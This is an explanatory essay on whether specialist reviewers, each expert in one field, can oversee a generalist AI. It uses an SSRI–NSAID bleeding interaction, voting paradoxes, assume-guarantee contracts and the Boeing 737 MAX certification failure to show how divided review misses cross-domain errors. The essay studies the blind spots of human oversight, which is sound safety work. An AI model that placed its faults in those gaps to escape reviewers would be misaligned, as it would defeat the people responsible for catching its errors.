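# Can specialist reviewers, each expert in one field, oversee an AI that works across all their fields?

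## What does it mean for narrow experts to oversee a generalist AI?

Human oversight of AI is the work people do to keep an AI system's mistakes from causing harm. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a deliberate activity in which one or more people monitor a system and intervene when professional judgment, set criteria or the law calls for it. People can check outputs before anyone uses them, as when a doctor reads an AI's draft treatment plan. They can also score outputs during training, where raters mark answers as better or worse and the developer adjusts the model to produce more of what the raters preferred. Or they may approve actions, as when an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks step by step on its own) needs a person's consent before it orders a drug.

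Oversight needs a person who can tell a good output from a bad one. According to Gaube and colleagues, an overseer can intervene only with enough understanding to recognise that something is wrong and enough control to do something about it. A doctor who can reject a plan has the control, but whether the doctor also has the understanding depends on what is in the plan. A missed error does more harm in training, because when raters give a high score to an answer with a hidden fault, they push the model towards more answers of that kind.

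That understanding is hardest to get when the system is a generalist AI, meaning one system that works in many expert fields and combines them in a single output. Current models have this breadth. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2026) tests models on everyday work from 44 occupations, and SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that by April 2026 graders rated the work of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at least as good as a professional's 84.9% of the time. In medicine, a Microsoft tool that simulates a panel of clinical experts was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases, according to *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* (Revell, 2026). Performance is still uneven. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard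 for an employee.

Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, observe that experts specialise more narrowly as tasks get harder, and expect future AI systems to produce solutions too technical or too cross-disciplinary for any one person to verify in full. The obvious answer is to divide the review among specialists. A specialist reviewer is someone qualified to judge the part of an output that lies in one field. In a divided review, each specialist reviewer judges only the part in their own field, and someone then combines the verdicts, usually by releasing the output if everyone has approved.

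### One patient, two drugs

Suppose a patient has moderate depression and an arthritic hip that anti-inflammatory gels have not helped. A generalist AI reads the record and recommends citalopram for the depression and ibuprofen tablets for the hip, with another drug to protect the stomach. Citalopram is a selective serotonin reuptake inhibitor (SSRI), a widely used type of antidepressant, and ibuprofen is a non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drug (NSAID). A psychiatrist reviews the antidepressant and a rheumatologist reviews the painkiller.

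Both reviewers can cite a guideline to support their approval. NICE, the institute that writes national clinical guidelines for England, treats SSRIs as the first choice of antidepressant for most people with depression of this severity. For osteoarthritis, it allows an oral NSAID when gels and creams have failed, provided the doctor also offers stomach protection.

Together, though, the two drugs make bleeding from the stomach and upper gut more likely. Alam, Qasswal and colleagues (2022), in *Selective serotonin reuptake inhibitors increase risk of upper gastrointestinal bleeding*, pooled ten studies that compared patients on both drugs with patients on an NSAID alone. The odds of a bleed were 75% higher on the combination (95% confidence interval 32% to 133%). Results varied considerably across the studies, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction. The team could not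 tell from the data how much of the variation was due to other medicines, such as blood thinners.

The two drugs act on separate parts of the body. NSAIDs block enzymes that the stomach needs to make its protective mucus and bicarbonate, so the lining wears and ulcers become more likely. SSRIs act on platelets, the blood cells that plug wounds. Platelets normally take up serotonin from the blood and release it at an injury, where it narrows the vessel and helps them clump. SSRIs block that uptake, so platelets reach the injury with almost no serotonin and the wound closes more slowly.

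A rough calculation shows why a psychiatrist who looks only at the citalopram would see little to worry about. If we set the odds of a bleed at 1 for a patient on neither drug, the odds on citalopram alone are about 1.38 (Gomez‐Lumbreras, Tawfik and colleagues, 2025, *Risk of gastrointestinal bleeding by specific SSRIs and SNRIs*), so the drug adds 0.38. An NSAID alone raises the risk about fourfold, according to a figure cited by Alam and colleagues, and a further 75% brings that to 7. In a patient who takes ibuprofen, then, the same citalopram adds 3, roughly eight times as much. These numbers come from different studies of different patients, so the calculation is only an illustration, and Gomez‐Lumbreras and colleagues stress that gastrointestinal bleeding is uncommon to begin with. Still, the risk of one part of the plan depends on another part, which the person judging the first part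 may never look at.

A fault of this kind is a cross-domain error, meaning that each part is acceptable by the standards of its own field but the combination is not. We can identify the fault exactly here because a third guideline covers the combination. NICE's *Depression in adults with a chronic physical health problem* advises against normally offering SSRIs to patients who take NSAIDs, and suggests other antidepressants, such as mirtazapine. It accepts the pair only if none of these suits the patient, and then only with stomach protection. The AI's plan includes stomach protection, because the arthritis guideline calls for it anyway, but skips the search for a different antidepressant.

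The example is an easy one. *Drug-disease and drug-drug interactions* (Dumbreck, Flynn and colleagues, 2015) notes that guideline writers largely proceed as though each patient had a single condition, but it also found that England's 2009 depression guideline did warn about taking SSRIs with NSAIDs or aspirin. This was the only drug interaction the guideline highlighted, out of many it could have mentioned. A current model has very probably read about this pair many times and would be likely to flag it. The pair is useful here because researchers have measured it. The cross-domain errors that ought to worry an overseer have the same structure, but much less has been written about them.

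### Three ways to miss the error

Suppose both reviewers approve the plan. They could have missed the problem for at least three quite different reasons, and we can't tell which from the approval alone.

The psychiatrist may have received only the psychiatric part of the plan, which didn't mention ibuprofen. They know that SSRIs and NSAIDs interact badly, and would have objected if they had known about the ibuprofen. This is an information gap, where a reviewer misses an error because nobody showed them the fact that reveals it.

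Alternatively, the rheumatologist received the whole plan and saw that it included citalopram. They knew how ibuprofen affects the stomach but not how citalopram affects platelets, so they did not realise the citalopram mattered. This is a knowledge gap, in which the reviewer sees every relevant fact but lacks the knowledge from another field needed to recognise the error. Sending this reviewer more of the record would not help. Publishing the missing knowledge is not enough either. NICE's guideline on depression with physical illness discusses drug interactions at length, but Dumbreck and colleagues note that the discussion is in an appendix of the full version, which few clinicians are likely to read.

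The remaining possibility is that both doctors saw both drugs and knew about the interaction, so neither information nor expertise was missing. The psychiatrist assumed the rheumatologist had weighed the bleeding risk, since stomach damage is a familiar problem with NSAIDs. The rheumatologist assumed that whoever looked at the antidepressant had checked it against the patient's other medicines. This is a responsibility gap, where an error goes unchecked because each reviewer thinks checking it is someone else's job. Gaube and colleagues therefore argue that oversight does not arise incidentally, and that an organisation that divides it among several people has to assign the tasks explicitly.

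Once an AI does the prescribing, the guidelines may leave no one responsible for checking a drug combination. The SSRI advice covers patients already taking an NSAID, and under the osteoarthritis guideline, the doctor should consider "current medication". Both leave the check to whoever prescribes second, but a plan that starts the two drugs on the same day has no second prescriber.

A simple test separates the three cases. If the reviewer objects once shown the missing fact, the problem was an information gap. If they object only after someone also explains the interaction, it was a knowledge gap. If they had the fact and the explanation all along, asking whose job they thought it was can reveal a responsibility gap. The gaps can also occur together. A hospital that sends every reviewer the full record closes the information gap, but may then discover that half of its reviewers do not know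 how to interpret the extra pages. It may also widen the responsibility gap, because a reviewer who knows that five colleagues have seen the same plan has more reason to assume that one of them checked it.

These gaps have different remedies, and a remedy for one may not close another. The remedy for information gaps is better transfer of facts. Researchers have studied this extensively in handoffs, where one clinician passes a case and responsibility for it to another. The remedy for knowledge gaps is to bring the other field's expertise into the review, through a meeting of specialists or an AI assistant. The remedy for responsibility gaps is an integrator, a person or system responsible for judging the combined output. The following sections discuss these remedies and which gap each one closes.

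### Scalable oversight

The wider problem, which AI researchers call scalable oversight, is how to supervise AI on tasks that human supervisors cannot fully judge unaided. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes the aim as reliable supervision, through labels, reward signals or critiques, that keeps working after models reach broadly human-level performance. Most proposals try to strengthen the overseer, often with the help of AI. In debate, for example, two copies of a model argue opposite sides and a human judge decides between them. In a post on the forum LessWrong, the researcher Ansh contrasts strengthening the overseer with accepting that supervision is weak and trying to get the AI to generalise correctly from it.

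Bowman and colleagues test such methods with a design called sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra had proposed earlier. The experimenter picks a task on which the model is more capable than ordinary people but less capable than experts. The ordinary people then try to get reliable work out of the model without help from the experts, who only grade the result at the end. In Cotra's example, non-clinicians try to make a language model give only appropriate medical advice, but they may not consult a clinician or the medical literature.

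Sandwiching doesn't suit specialist reviewers well. It ranks everyone on one scale, with the lay participant at the bottom and the expert at the top, but a psychiatrist who reads the two-drug plan belongs at the top for one line and much nearer the bottom for the next. It also relies on graders who have all the skills and knowledge the task requires. There may be no such person for an output that combines several fields, and then nobody can tell at the end of the experiment whether the oversight worked. Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing combinations where someone has already established the right answer, which is one reason to use drug interactions.

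### Why medicine, and where the comparison breaks down

There is little direct evidence on how people oversee AI at work. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of software developers who work with AI agents, describes most of the existing research as either controlled experiments on artificial checking tasks or conceptual argument.

Medicine has a much longer record of dividing work among specialists. It split into specialties generations ago, and a patient with several long-term conditions may be treated by several of them at once. Hospital records show both the drugs a patient was taking and any bleed that followed, so researchers could measure the bleeding risk when drugs from psychiatry and rheumatology are combined. Each specialty also writes down its standards, so a reviewer can check whether two parts of a plan are each acceptable in their own field by reading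 two guidelines. That would be hard to do in a field like corporate strategy.

The comparison has limits. Gaube and colleagues distinguish people who do a task with an AI system from people who oversee it. In their example, software looks for bleeding in a head scan. The radiologist who reads the scan with its help is doing the task, while the senior radiologist who audits the diagnoses and the safety officer who watches for a decline in the software's performance are overseeing it. Nearly all research on medical error concerns people who do the task, and they can act on what they notice. They can ask a patient about painkillers bought at a pharmacy, order a blood test, or change the prescription when the patient comes back with stomach pain. A reviewer of AI output judges a finished document and, unless someone arranges otherwise, can't question the patient or follow up later.

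A generalist AI also combines the fields itself, before any human sees the result. When two doctors treat the same patient, a conflict between their plans may come to light because they disagree or because the pharmacist calls. The AI settles such a conflict internally, and its plan may not mention it. Its mistakes will probably also differ in kind from a doctor's. A tired doctor may forget a well-known drug interaction, whereas a model that has learned the medical literature seems more likely to err where that literature is sparse, and it can repeat the same mistake for every similar patient. Hospital error rates are therefore poor estimates of AI error rates.

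People reviewing an AI's plan have some advantages over hospital specialists. The AI has read the whole record, no facts are lost between authors, and sending every reviewer the complete plan takes almost no effort. Hospital studies of lost information may therefore overstate the information gap in AI review. Studies of what specialists know outside their own field should apply more directly, because the reviewers would be the same people with the same training.

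## When do separately sound reviews add up to a sound whole?

How many errors a divided review can catch depends on both how good the reviewers are and where the errors lie. To see how much their location matters, suppose an output has two parts, each set to 0 or 1 by its own coin toss, and the output is wrong exactly when the two parts match. Half of all outputs are then wrong.

The output is wrong if its two parts are both 0 or both 1. Whichever value a reviewer sees in the left part, there is a 50% chance that the right part matches it, so they are as uncertain about the output as they were before they looked. The same is true of a reviewer who sees only the right part. More training would not help either of them, because nothing in their own part distinguishes a good output from a bad one.

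Together, the two reviewers have all the information. If each told a third person which digit they had seen, that person could catch every error. But suppose each sends only an approval, and an organisation releases any output that both approve. Each reviewer then effectively has a list of digits they will accept, and the organisation releases any combination of a digit from one list and a digit from the other. If both reviewers accept both 0 and 1, all four combinations get through, including the two wrong ones. They can prevent this by agreeing in advance that the left reviewer will accept only 0 and the right reviewer only 1. Everything they release is then correct, but they also block the correct output with 1 on the left and 0 on the right.

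The patient with depression and an arthritic hip is a milder case of the same problem. Suppose the options are citalopram or mirtazapine for the depression, and ibuprofen or another type of painkiller for the hip. Of the four possible plans, doctors should normally avoid only citalopram with ibuprofen. A psychiatrist who can't see which painkiller the plan includes must either approve citalopram and sometimes let the bad pair through, or refuse it to everyone, including patients who will never take ibuprofen.

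Separate reviewers can approve every sound output and reject every faulty one only if any acceptable part from one field is safe with any acceptable part from the other. Errors are then separable, meaning that every faulty output has at least one part whose fault its reviewer could find alone. A plan that treats a fungal toenail with a lacquer and short sight with new glasses probably meets this condition. Where the condition fails, separate reviews will let some errors through or block some sound outputs.

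### Better specialists and the errors between them

Most real reviews will fall between the coin-toss and toenail examples. Suppose a generalist AI makes 100 errors, of which 80 each lie within a single field and 20 are cross-domain. Specialist reviewers catch 90% of the errors within their fields. They also catch 10% of the cross-domain errors, because some know a little about a neighbouring field. These numbers are invented, but we can use them to compare the value of different improvements.

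| Errors caught inside one field | Cross-domain errors caught | Total caught, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% (72 of 80) | 10% (2 of 20) | 74 |
| 99% (about 79 of 80) | 10% (2 of 20) | about 81 |
| 100% (80 of 80) | 10% (2 of 20) | 82 |
| 90% (72 of 80) | 50% (10 of 20) | 82 |

To go from 90% to 99%, the specialists would have to eliminate nine out of ten of their remaining mistakes in their own fields. That would be a remarkable improvement, but it would raise the total only from 74 to about 81. Even if they made no mistakes in their own fields, the total would be only 82. The hospital could also reach 82 with its existing reviewers if it found a way to catch half of the cross-domain errors.

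Raising the reviewers' accuracy also makes cross-domain errors a larger share of those that remain. With the original reviewers, 26 errors get through, 18 of them cross-domain. With the 99% reviewers, about 19 get through, nearly all cross-domain. An audit might not reveal these cross-domain errors if the hospital sends the same separate parts to more senior specialists. These specialists will mostly find errors inside their own fields, so the reviewers will appear to catch close to 90% of all errors.

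Improving the AI has a similar effect. Suppose the developer trains the model on the specialists' verdicts until its single-field errors fall from 80 to 20, while its cross-domain errors stay at 20. The same reviewers now catch 18 single-field errors and 2 cross-domain errors, which is half of the total, down from 74%. Patients are better off, since 20 errors reach them instead of 26. But the review now adds much less protection, even though no reviewer has got worse.

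How serious this is depends on the share of errors that are cross-domain, which we can't work out by logic. The number of pairs of fields grows much faster than the number of fields, which is one reason to worry. Each of n fields can pair with n − 1 others, and counting each pair once gives n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so five fields have 10 pairs and 26 have 325. A plan can also have errors that appear only when three parts are combined, and 26 fields have 2,600 possible trios.

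Most of these combinations may be harmless. Two parts of a plan can interfere only through something they share, such as an organ, an enzyme that breaks down both drugs, or the hours a patient can spend on exercises each week. The toenail lacquer and the glasses share almost nothing. A single patient's plan also rarely involves more than a handful of fields. If only one pairing in twenty could cause harm, 26 fields would have about 16 dangerous pairings, and a hospital could put those on a checklist. But someone would first have to identify them. Dismissing a pairing as harmless requires a judgement about both fields, which a specialist in one of them may not be able to make.

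### Why voting does not solve the problem

An organisation could instead show every reviewer the whole plan, so that nobody lacks a relevant fact, and let them all vote on every question. Suppose a psychiatrist, a rheumatologist and a gastroenterologist review the two-drug plan this way. The psychiatrist wants citalopram and would give up ibuprofen to avoid the interaction, while the rheumatologist wants ibuprofen and would give up citalopram. The gastroenterologist thinks the pair is safe enough with stomach protection.

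| Reviewer | Give citalopram? | Give ibuprofen? | Avoid giving both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychiatrist | Yes | No | Yes |
| Rheumatologist | No | Yes | Yes |
| Gastroenterologist | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Each reviewer's answers are consistent, but the majority's answers together require both giving the patient the two drugs and not giving the two together. List and Pettit (2002) call this the discursive dilemma in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*. Legal scholars had already noticed it in courts with several judges. A majority may find that a contract was valid, and another majority may find that the defendant's conduct breached it, while only one judge in three believes both and would hold the defendant liable.

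Another of their examples shows a more serious problem for divided review. Three employees must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device. They agree that this makes sense only if the danger is serious, the device works and they can afford the loss. Each employee rejects exactly one of these conditions, and no two reject the same one. All three therefore oppose the purchase, yet each condition passes by two votes to one. Similarly, a hospital that held a separate vote on each part of a plan could release one that all its reviewers thought was wrong.

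Changing the voting rule doesn't remove the difficulty. List and Pettit consider procedures that accept any set of individually rational opinions, give every person the same weight and treat every question in the same way. They prove that no such procedure can always produce a group verdict that is complete, consistent and includes everything that follows logically from it. The proof covers both majority voting and a rule that requires two-thirds.

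Giving each specialist the last word in their own field can produce a treatment plan opposed by the specialists who approved its parts. Equal weight for everyone looks like the obvious property to drop, since a psychiatrist's opinion on antidepressants ought to count for more than a rheumatologist's. But suppose the psychiatrist approves citalopram and the rheumatologist approves ibuprofen, each having the last word on their own drug. The patient then gets both drugs, even though both specialists think the patient should not have both.

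List and Pettit go through several ways out, and each has a cost in a review of this kind:

- The reviewers can discuss the case until their opinions line up. Majority voting is safe with an odd number of people if they can stand in a row so that, on every question, those who say yes are all on one side. The group then always adopts the opinions of the person in the middle. Nothing guarantees that discussion will get them there.
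- They can settle some questions first and deduce the rest. If they start with the two drugs, the patient gets both. If they start with citalopram and the need to avoid the pair, the ibuprofen goes. The order of the questions decides the treatment, and the reviewers may not agree on the order.
- They can demand a larger majority. With k questions, a threshold above (k − 1)/k rules out contradictions. Here there are three questions, so an answer needs more than two-thirds of the votes, which means all three reviewers. None of the majority's answers passes, and the patient gets no decision.
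- They can give one person the authority to decide, at least when the votes conflict. That person is an integrator.

The theorem proves only that contradictions can happen, not how often they do. A hospital can also avoid them by voting once on the whole plan. In the table, the psychiatrist and the rheumatologist would both vote against giving the two drugs together, and the plan would fail. But this works only if each reviewer can judge the whole plan, and divided review exists because specialists often can't.

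### Checking parts under written assumptions

Reviewers can divide up a system even when its parts interact, provided that each reviewer writes down what their approval relies on and someone checks it against the other parts. Engineers call this assume-guarantee reasoning, and *Compositional specification in rewriting logic* (2019) traces it to a 1985 paper by the computer scientist Amir Pnueli. Each component has a contract made up of assumptions and guarantees. The assumptions describe the conditions in which the component will operate, and the guarantees describe what it will deliver whenever those conditions hold (Narter, Zhao and Incer, *Computing GR(1) Assume–Guarantee Contracts*, 2026). Because the contract separates the two, engineers can analyse each component independently, according to *A Correct Algorithm for Identifying Independent Variable Sets in Reactive Systems* (2023).

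For the two-drug plan, the psychiatrist could approve citalopram and state the assumption that the patient takes nothing else that makes bleeding more likely. The rheumatologist could approve ibuprofen and list its effects on the rest of the body, including a higher risk of stomach bleeding. Someone who compares the two documents will see the conflict without knowing how either drug works. This requires each specialist to describe their own part in terms the other can use, but not to learn the other's field.

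A component meets its contract if its guarantees hold whenever its assumptions are true. If the assumptions are false, it still meets the contract whether or not the guarantees hold, so it can do harm in conditions that its designers ruled out. Even if two components both meet their contracts, we can't yet conclude that either one's guarantees hold. Someone must first show that both sets of assumptions are true, using facts about the outside world and the guarantees of the other component.

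That argument also needs a starting point that doesn't assume what it is meant to prove. Suppose the psychiatrist guarantees that the antidepressant is safe if the painkiller is, and the rheumatologist guarantees that the painkiller is safe if the antidepressant is. Both promises hold logically even if neither drug is safe, which is a small example of the responsibility gap.

Narter and colleagues illustrate the method with a car's emergency-braking system. Supervisor software picks a speed based on the distance to an obstacle, and the vehicle tries to follow it. The car's speed one second later, in metres per second, should not exceed the present distance in metres minus a margin of 1. If the obstacle is 4 metres away, the limit is 3 metres per second. But the vehicle guarantees only that its speed will be within 0.5 of the command, so the supervisor must ask for no more than 2.5. An engineer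 who checked only the supervisor might well approve a command of 3, and one who checked only the vehicle might approve the tolerance of 0.5. The car could then reach 3.5 and use up half of its safety margin. The researchers' software derives conditions like the 2.5 limit from the contracts, so nobody has to spot them by eye.

Even the assumptions can be inadequate when combined. The earlier study of automated driving on which the example draws assumed that urgent hazards would keep clearing and that milder warnings would too. Each assumption seems sufficient to let the car move eventually. But if hazards and warnings alternate forever without a gap, both assumptions are true and the car never gets a moment free of both. Narter and colleagues replaced them with a single stronger assumption, that moments with neither condition will keep occurring.

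The method's main weakness is that reviewers can compare only the assumptions that someone wrote down. The psychiatrist would mention bleeding only because they already know that citalopram affects it. A written assumption can also differ from the one a component depends on. *Monitoring Assumptions in Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2016) studies programs that check for broken assumptions as they run. Because such a program can't directly observe the contract's assumption about the outside world, it can check only the related assumption built into its own code, and it misses some violations. A medical equivalent would be software that finds no NSAID on a patient's medication list, although the patient buys ibuprofen at a supermarket.

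### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aircraft certification divides review among specialists, has decades of practice in writing down assumptions, and usually works. *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), a report by the Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR), gives a five-year worldwide average of one fatal airliner crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights. JATR was a panel of specialists from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), NASA and the aviation authorities of nine other countries or regions. The FAA asked the panel to review the certification of the 737 MAX's flight control system, assess whether Boeing had shown that the system met the applicable standards, and recommend any warranted improvements to the process.

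Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than earlier 737s. Tests showed that the engines would probably affect the aircraft's handling, so Boeing added software called MCAS (the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System). When a sensor reports that the angle between the wing and the oncoming air is too high, MCAS lowers the nose by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. According to KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the official Indonesian investigation of Lion Air flight 610, MCAS was also meant to make the aircraft feel so much like its predecessor that pilots would need no simulator training.

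On 29 October 2018, a sensor on the Lion Air flight gave a falsely high reading, MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea. An Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in March 2019 after a similar sequence. The two accidents killed 346 people, according to DW's *Boeing and FAA at fault over 737 MAX certification*.

#### A function in pieces

No certification document given to the FAA evaluated MCAS as a complete function. Because the 737 MAX was a modified version of an existing aircraft, many of the documents were revisions of older ones, and JATR found the description of MCAS scattered among several of them. Boeing showed compliance change by change and rule by rule. It did most of its failure analysis on individual changes or subsystems, and reused parts of the previous model's safety assessment without sufficiently checking that they still applied.

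Some people at the FAA knew about MCAS, but the information reached disconnected groups in fragments, so it was hard for anyone to see what the system could do. JATR believed that if the FAA's technical staff had known the details, they would probably have demanded a formal analysis, which would probably have revealed that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, the surface pilots use to raise the nose. Boeing also removed the description of MCAS from the draft operating manual for pilots, and the FAA board that assessed training needs was not fully aware of the function.

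The sensor fell outside the review for a different reason. Under the rules for modified aircraft, certification covered "change and areas affected by the change". Boeing had not changed the sensor, and adding MCAS did not affect how it worked. The sensor did affect MCAS, but the rule did not cover unchanged parts that affected the change.

#### Assumptions that nobody examined together

Boeing's safety case for MCAS relied on several assumptions about pilots, and most of them had a precedent. One was that a pilot would notice a malfunction within one second and respond correctly within three more. MCAS moves the stabiliser 0.27 degrees per second, so in those four seconds it would move it just over 1 degree, which a pilot could easily overcome. The timing came from FAA guidance for test pilots, who know which fault is coming and are told how long to wait before they correct it. JATR found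 no studies supporting this timing and cited research in which airline pilots took much longer.

A second design decision undermined the calculation. MCAS could originally move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. Boeing later extended the function to low speeds and raised the limit there to 2.5 degrees. According to KNKT, Boeing's simulator tests of unwanted activation covered the 0.6-degree movement but never the 2.5-degree one. JATR found no documented safety analysis of the MCAS software after the version that contained only the high-speed values. Boeing had judged high speed to be the critical case, so it did not revise the assessment.

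Boeing's engineers and test pilots discussed the possibility of MCAS activating several times. They concluded that this would be no worse than a single activation, assuming the pilots returned the aircraft to balance after each one. The conclusion follows from that assumption, but if the pilots correct only part of the movement each time, the remainder accumulates.

Boeing had also analysed failures of the angle sensors, but only in what it took to be the worst case, with one sensor lost and the other giving false readings. It already rated that case as catastrophic, so it did not update the analysis when it added MCAS. The analysis therefore left out the case of a single sensor giving false readings, which was less serious on the old aircraft but could now set off MCAS.

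The pilots faced the effects of all these assumptions at once. The false reading that triggered MCAS also set off airspeed and altitude warnings and made the control column shake as if the aircraft were about to stall. The pilots had to find the cause of the nose-down movement amid these warnings, without having been told that MCAS existed. KNKT reports that the Lion Air captain pulled back on the column within two seconds of the first activation, but the stabiliser kept moving for ten seconds before he used the electric trim switches, which move it back. Using the switches also reset MCAS, which could act again five seconds later. By the end, the force needed on the column had reached 103 pounds.

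A different crew had flown the same aircraft the day before with the same fault. They took 3 minutes and 40 seconds to understand the problem, switched off the stabiliser's electric trim and landed safely. This shows that pilots could recover from the fault, but the crew needed far longer than the assumed four seconds.

Boeing recorded many of its assumptions on coordination sheets, separately from the database of design requirements, and JATR saw no clear process for checking that they remained valid as the design changed. In assume-guarantee terms, nobody compared the recorded assumptions again with the parts they depended on. Expertise was also divided among the FAA's pilots, since those who worked on certification did not necessarily know how airlines operate and those who worked on operations did not necessarily know the details of certification.

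#### How far the case supports the argument

The 737 MAX was only partly a case of sound parts that combined badly. A flight-control specialist with an accurate description of MCAS could have objected to its reliance on one sensor, or asked why nobody had simulated the full movement. JATR found that Boeing went against its own instructions by relying on pilots as the main protection before trying to remove the hazard by design. It also reported signs of undue pressure on Boeing employees who approved work on the FAA's behalf. Those employees' unit had about 1,500 people, while the FAA office that oversaw it had 45. More independent specialists would probably have helped, even in a review divided by field.

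Maintenance also contributed to the crash. According to HeraldNet's *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance*, the sensor on the Lion Air aircraft was a replacement that an earlier repair had left 21 degrees out of alignment. The engineer who installed it did not record the test values that would have shown whether it was reading correctly, and the previous day's crew left important problems out of their report. Indonesia's investigators (KNKT) also found that Lion Air classed a fault as repetitive if it occurred twice in 30 days, while its maintenance contractor waited for a third occurrence. They listed nine contributing factors, according to Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019), and defined these as things whose absence would have made the accident less likely or less severe.

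Investigators disagreed more sharply about the Ethiopian crash. Ethiopia's final report names repeated MCAS commands due to a false sensor reading as the only probable cause. The US National Transportation Safety Board argued that the crew's handling of the emergency was also a cause, according to Fear of Landing's *Controversy Surrounds Final Report on Ethiopian flight 302*.

Even so, the accidents resemble a failure of divided review in one important respect. JATR found that the FAA and Boeing had followed the applicable rules when they decided which standards the modified aircraft had to meet, so stricter compliance would not have brought the sensor into the review. It judged that the process dealt well with separate changes but poorly with their cumulative effects and with how systems and people interact.

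#### What changed

Airlines could not fly the 737 MAX for 20 months while Boeing and regulators made changes. The FAA set up an independent board of experts in aircraft safety, systems and flight testing to evaluate the redesigned MCAS (FAA, *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report*, 2022). In its review of the aircraft's return to service, the FAA (2021) treated MCAS's use of a single sensor and its repeated commands as separate safety issues.

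JATR also recommended changes to certification. It wanted regulators to presume that a modification affects the whole aircraft until the manufacturer shows otherwise. Reviewers would also have to examine the areas that affect a change, which would have included the sensor. The FAA would hold mandatory reviews of the complete aircraft, including its crew, and reject descriptions of a function that are scattered across several documents. Manufacturers would keep their assumptions visible and recheck them after each design change.

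JATR also urged the FAA to encourage manufacturers to have a safety group that is independent of the designers, assesses the aircraft as a whole and has the authority to influence the design. Such a group is an integrator. Boeing and the FAA spent nearly five years certifying the first 737 MAX, and thousands of flights could then rely on that approval. A generalist AI may combine the fields differently for every patient, so a hospital integrator would have to repeat at least part of the work for each new plan.

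## How common are medical errors that no single specialty can see?

The value of an integrator depends on the share of errors that are cross-domain, and there is no good estimate of this share for a generalist AI. The closest evidence comes from human medicine. It is much better for treatment than for diagnosis because researchers can search prescription records for conflicts.

### Conflicts between guidelines

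Most official treatment advice comes in single-disease guidelines, but many patients have multimorbidity (two or more long-term conditions). For example, a 79-year-old woman might have type 2 diabetes, osteoporosis, osteoarthritis, high blood pressure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD, a lasting narrowing of the airways). A doctor who followed the guidelines available in 2005 for all five would have prescribed her 12 medicines, some of which could have interacted with each other or made another of her diseases worse.

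An invented patient like this shows only that conflicts are possible. Dumbreck and colleagues point out that researchers usually hand-picked the conditions, which probably made the problem look bigger than it is. Dumbreck's team instead searched systematically. They started with three NICE guidelines, for type 2 diabetes, depression and heart failure, and added nine for conditions that often accompany them, such as atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat), osteoarthritis, dementia and chronic kidney disease.

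A general practitioner (GP) and two pharmacists listed every drug that the 12 guidelines recommended starting for long-term use. They then looked up the drugs from the three main guidelines in the *British National Formulary*, the reference book UK clinicians mostly use to check interactions. They recorded each potentially serious interaction with another recommended drug, and each case where a drug was unsuitable for someone with one of the other 11 conditions. They also checked whether the guideline mentioned the problem.

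| Guideline | Drugs recommended | Potentially serious drug-drug interactions | Drug-drug interactions the guideline highlights | Drug-disease conflicts | Drug-disease conflicts that involve kidney disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type 2 diabetes | 23 | 133 | 2 | 32 | 27 |
| Depression | 13 | 89 | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| Heart failure | 11 | 111 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

Bleeding was the most common potential harm from the depression and heart failure drugs. For the diabetes drugs, it was harm to the heart and circulation, such as a severe drop in blood pressure. Some of the interactions involved drugs that nearly every patient with the condition should receive. SSRIs, the first choice for depression, accounted for 19 of the 89 interactions in the depression guideline.

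The formulary labels a drug pair "potentially serious" if doctors should avoid it or prescribe it only with caution and monitoring. The label describes how bad the harm would be, not how likely it is, so a pair that injures one patient in ten thousand can have the same label as a pair that injures one in ten.

The counts also include some pairs from within a single guideline, so not all of them are cross-domain. Most pairs are harmless. The other 11 guidelines recommend 112 drugs or drug classes, counting repeats, which could pair with the 23 diabetes drugs in 2,576 ways. The 133 interactions are about one in twenty of these pairs. The true fraction may be higher, because some drugs appear in more than one guideline, so there are fewer distinct pairs. The interactions are also unevenly spread, and nine of the diabetes drugs had none.

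Conflicts between a drug and a disease were rare, except for those involving kidney disease. The kidneys clear many drugs from the blood, so kidney disease can matter to almost any prescriber. The kidney count is also higher because, for this condition alone, the panel included advice to change a dose as well as advice to avoid a drug. Dose changes make up 14 of the 27 kidney conflicts in the diabetes guideline. Dumbreck and colleagues suggest that guideline writers decide case by case whether kidney disease is common enough among their patients to discuss. About 23% of people with heart failure have kidney disease, compared with about 4% of people with depression.

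A GP and two pharmacists who were assigned to look for these conflicts found them using a standard reference book, without needing a diabetes specialist, a psychiatrist or a cardiologist. For these pairs, the guidelines seem to omit the conflicts more because nobody was responsible for checking than because nobody knew about them. The guideline writers did have a reason to leave them out. Dumbreck and colleagues accept that there are too many interactions to list and that guidelines must stay short, and they recommend interactive tools instead. Doctors who prescribe from a guideline can also consult the formulary, so they may still catch a conflict that the guideline omits.

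Software could run the same check on every plan a generalist AI writes. But a panel using a reference book can find only the conflicts the book lists. The 133 interactions in the diabetes guideline were all known conflicts, and the search could not show how many more there are that nobody has described.

### From a conflict on paper to a harmed patient

Conflicting treatment is common among real patients too. Dumbreck and colleagues cite a US survey in which a fifth of older adults were taking a drug for one condition that could worsen another. The survey used a looser standard than theirs and counted, for example, beta blockers for heart disease in people with COPD, although the benefit outweighs the risk for most such patients. They also report that harm from medicines causes an estimated 6.5% of unplanned hospital admissions in the UK, and that interactions cause a considerable share of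 this harm.

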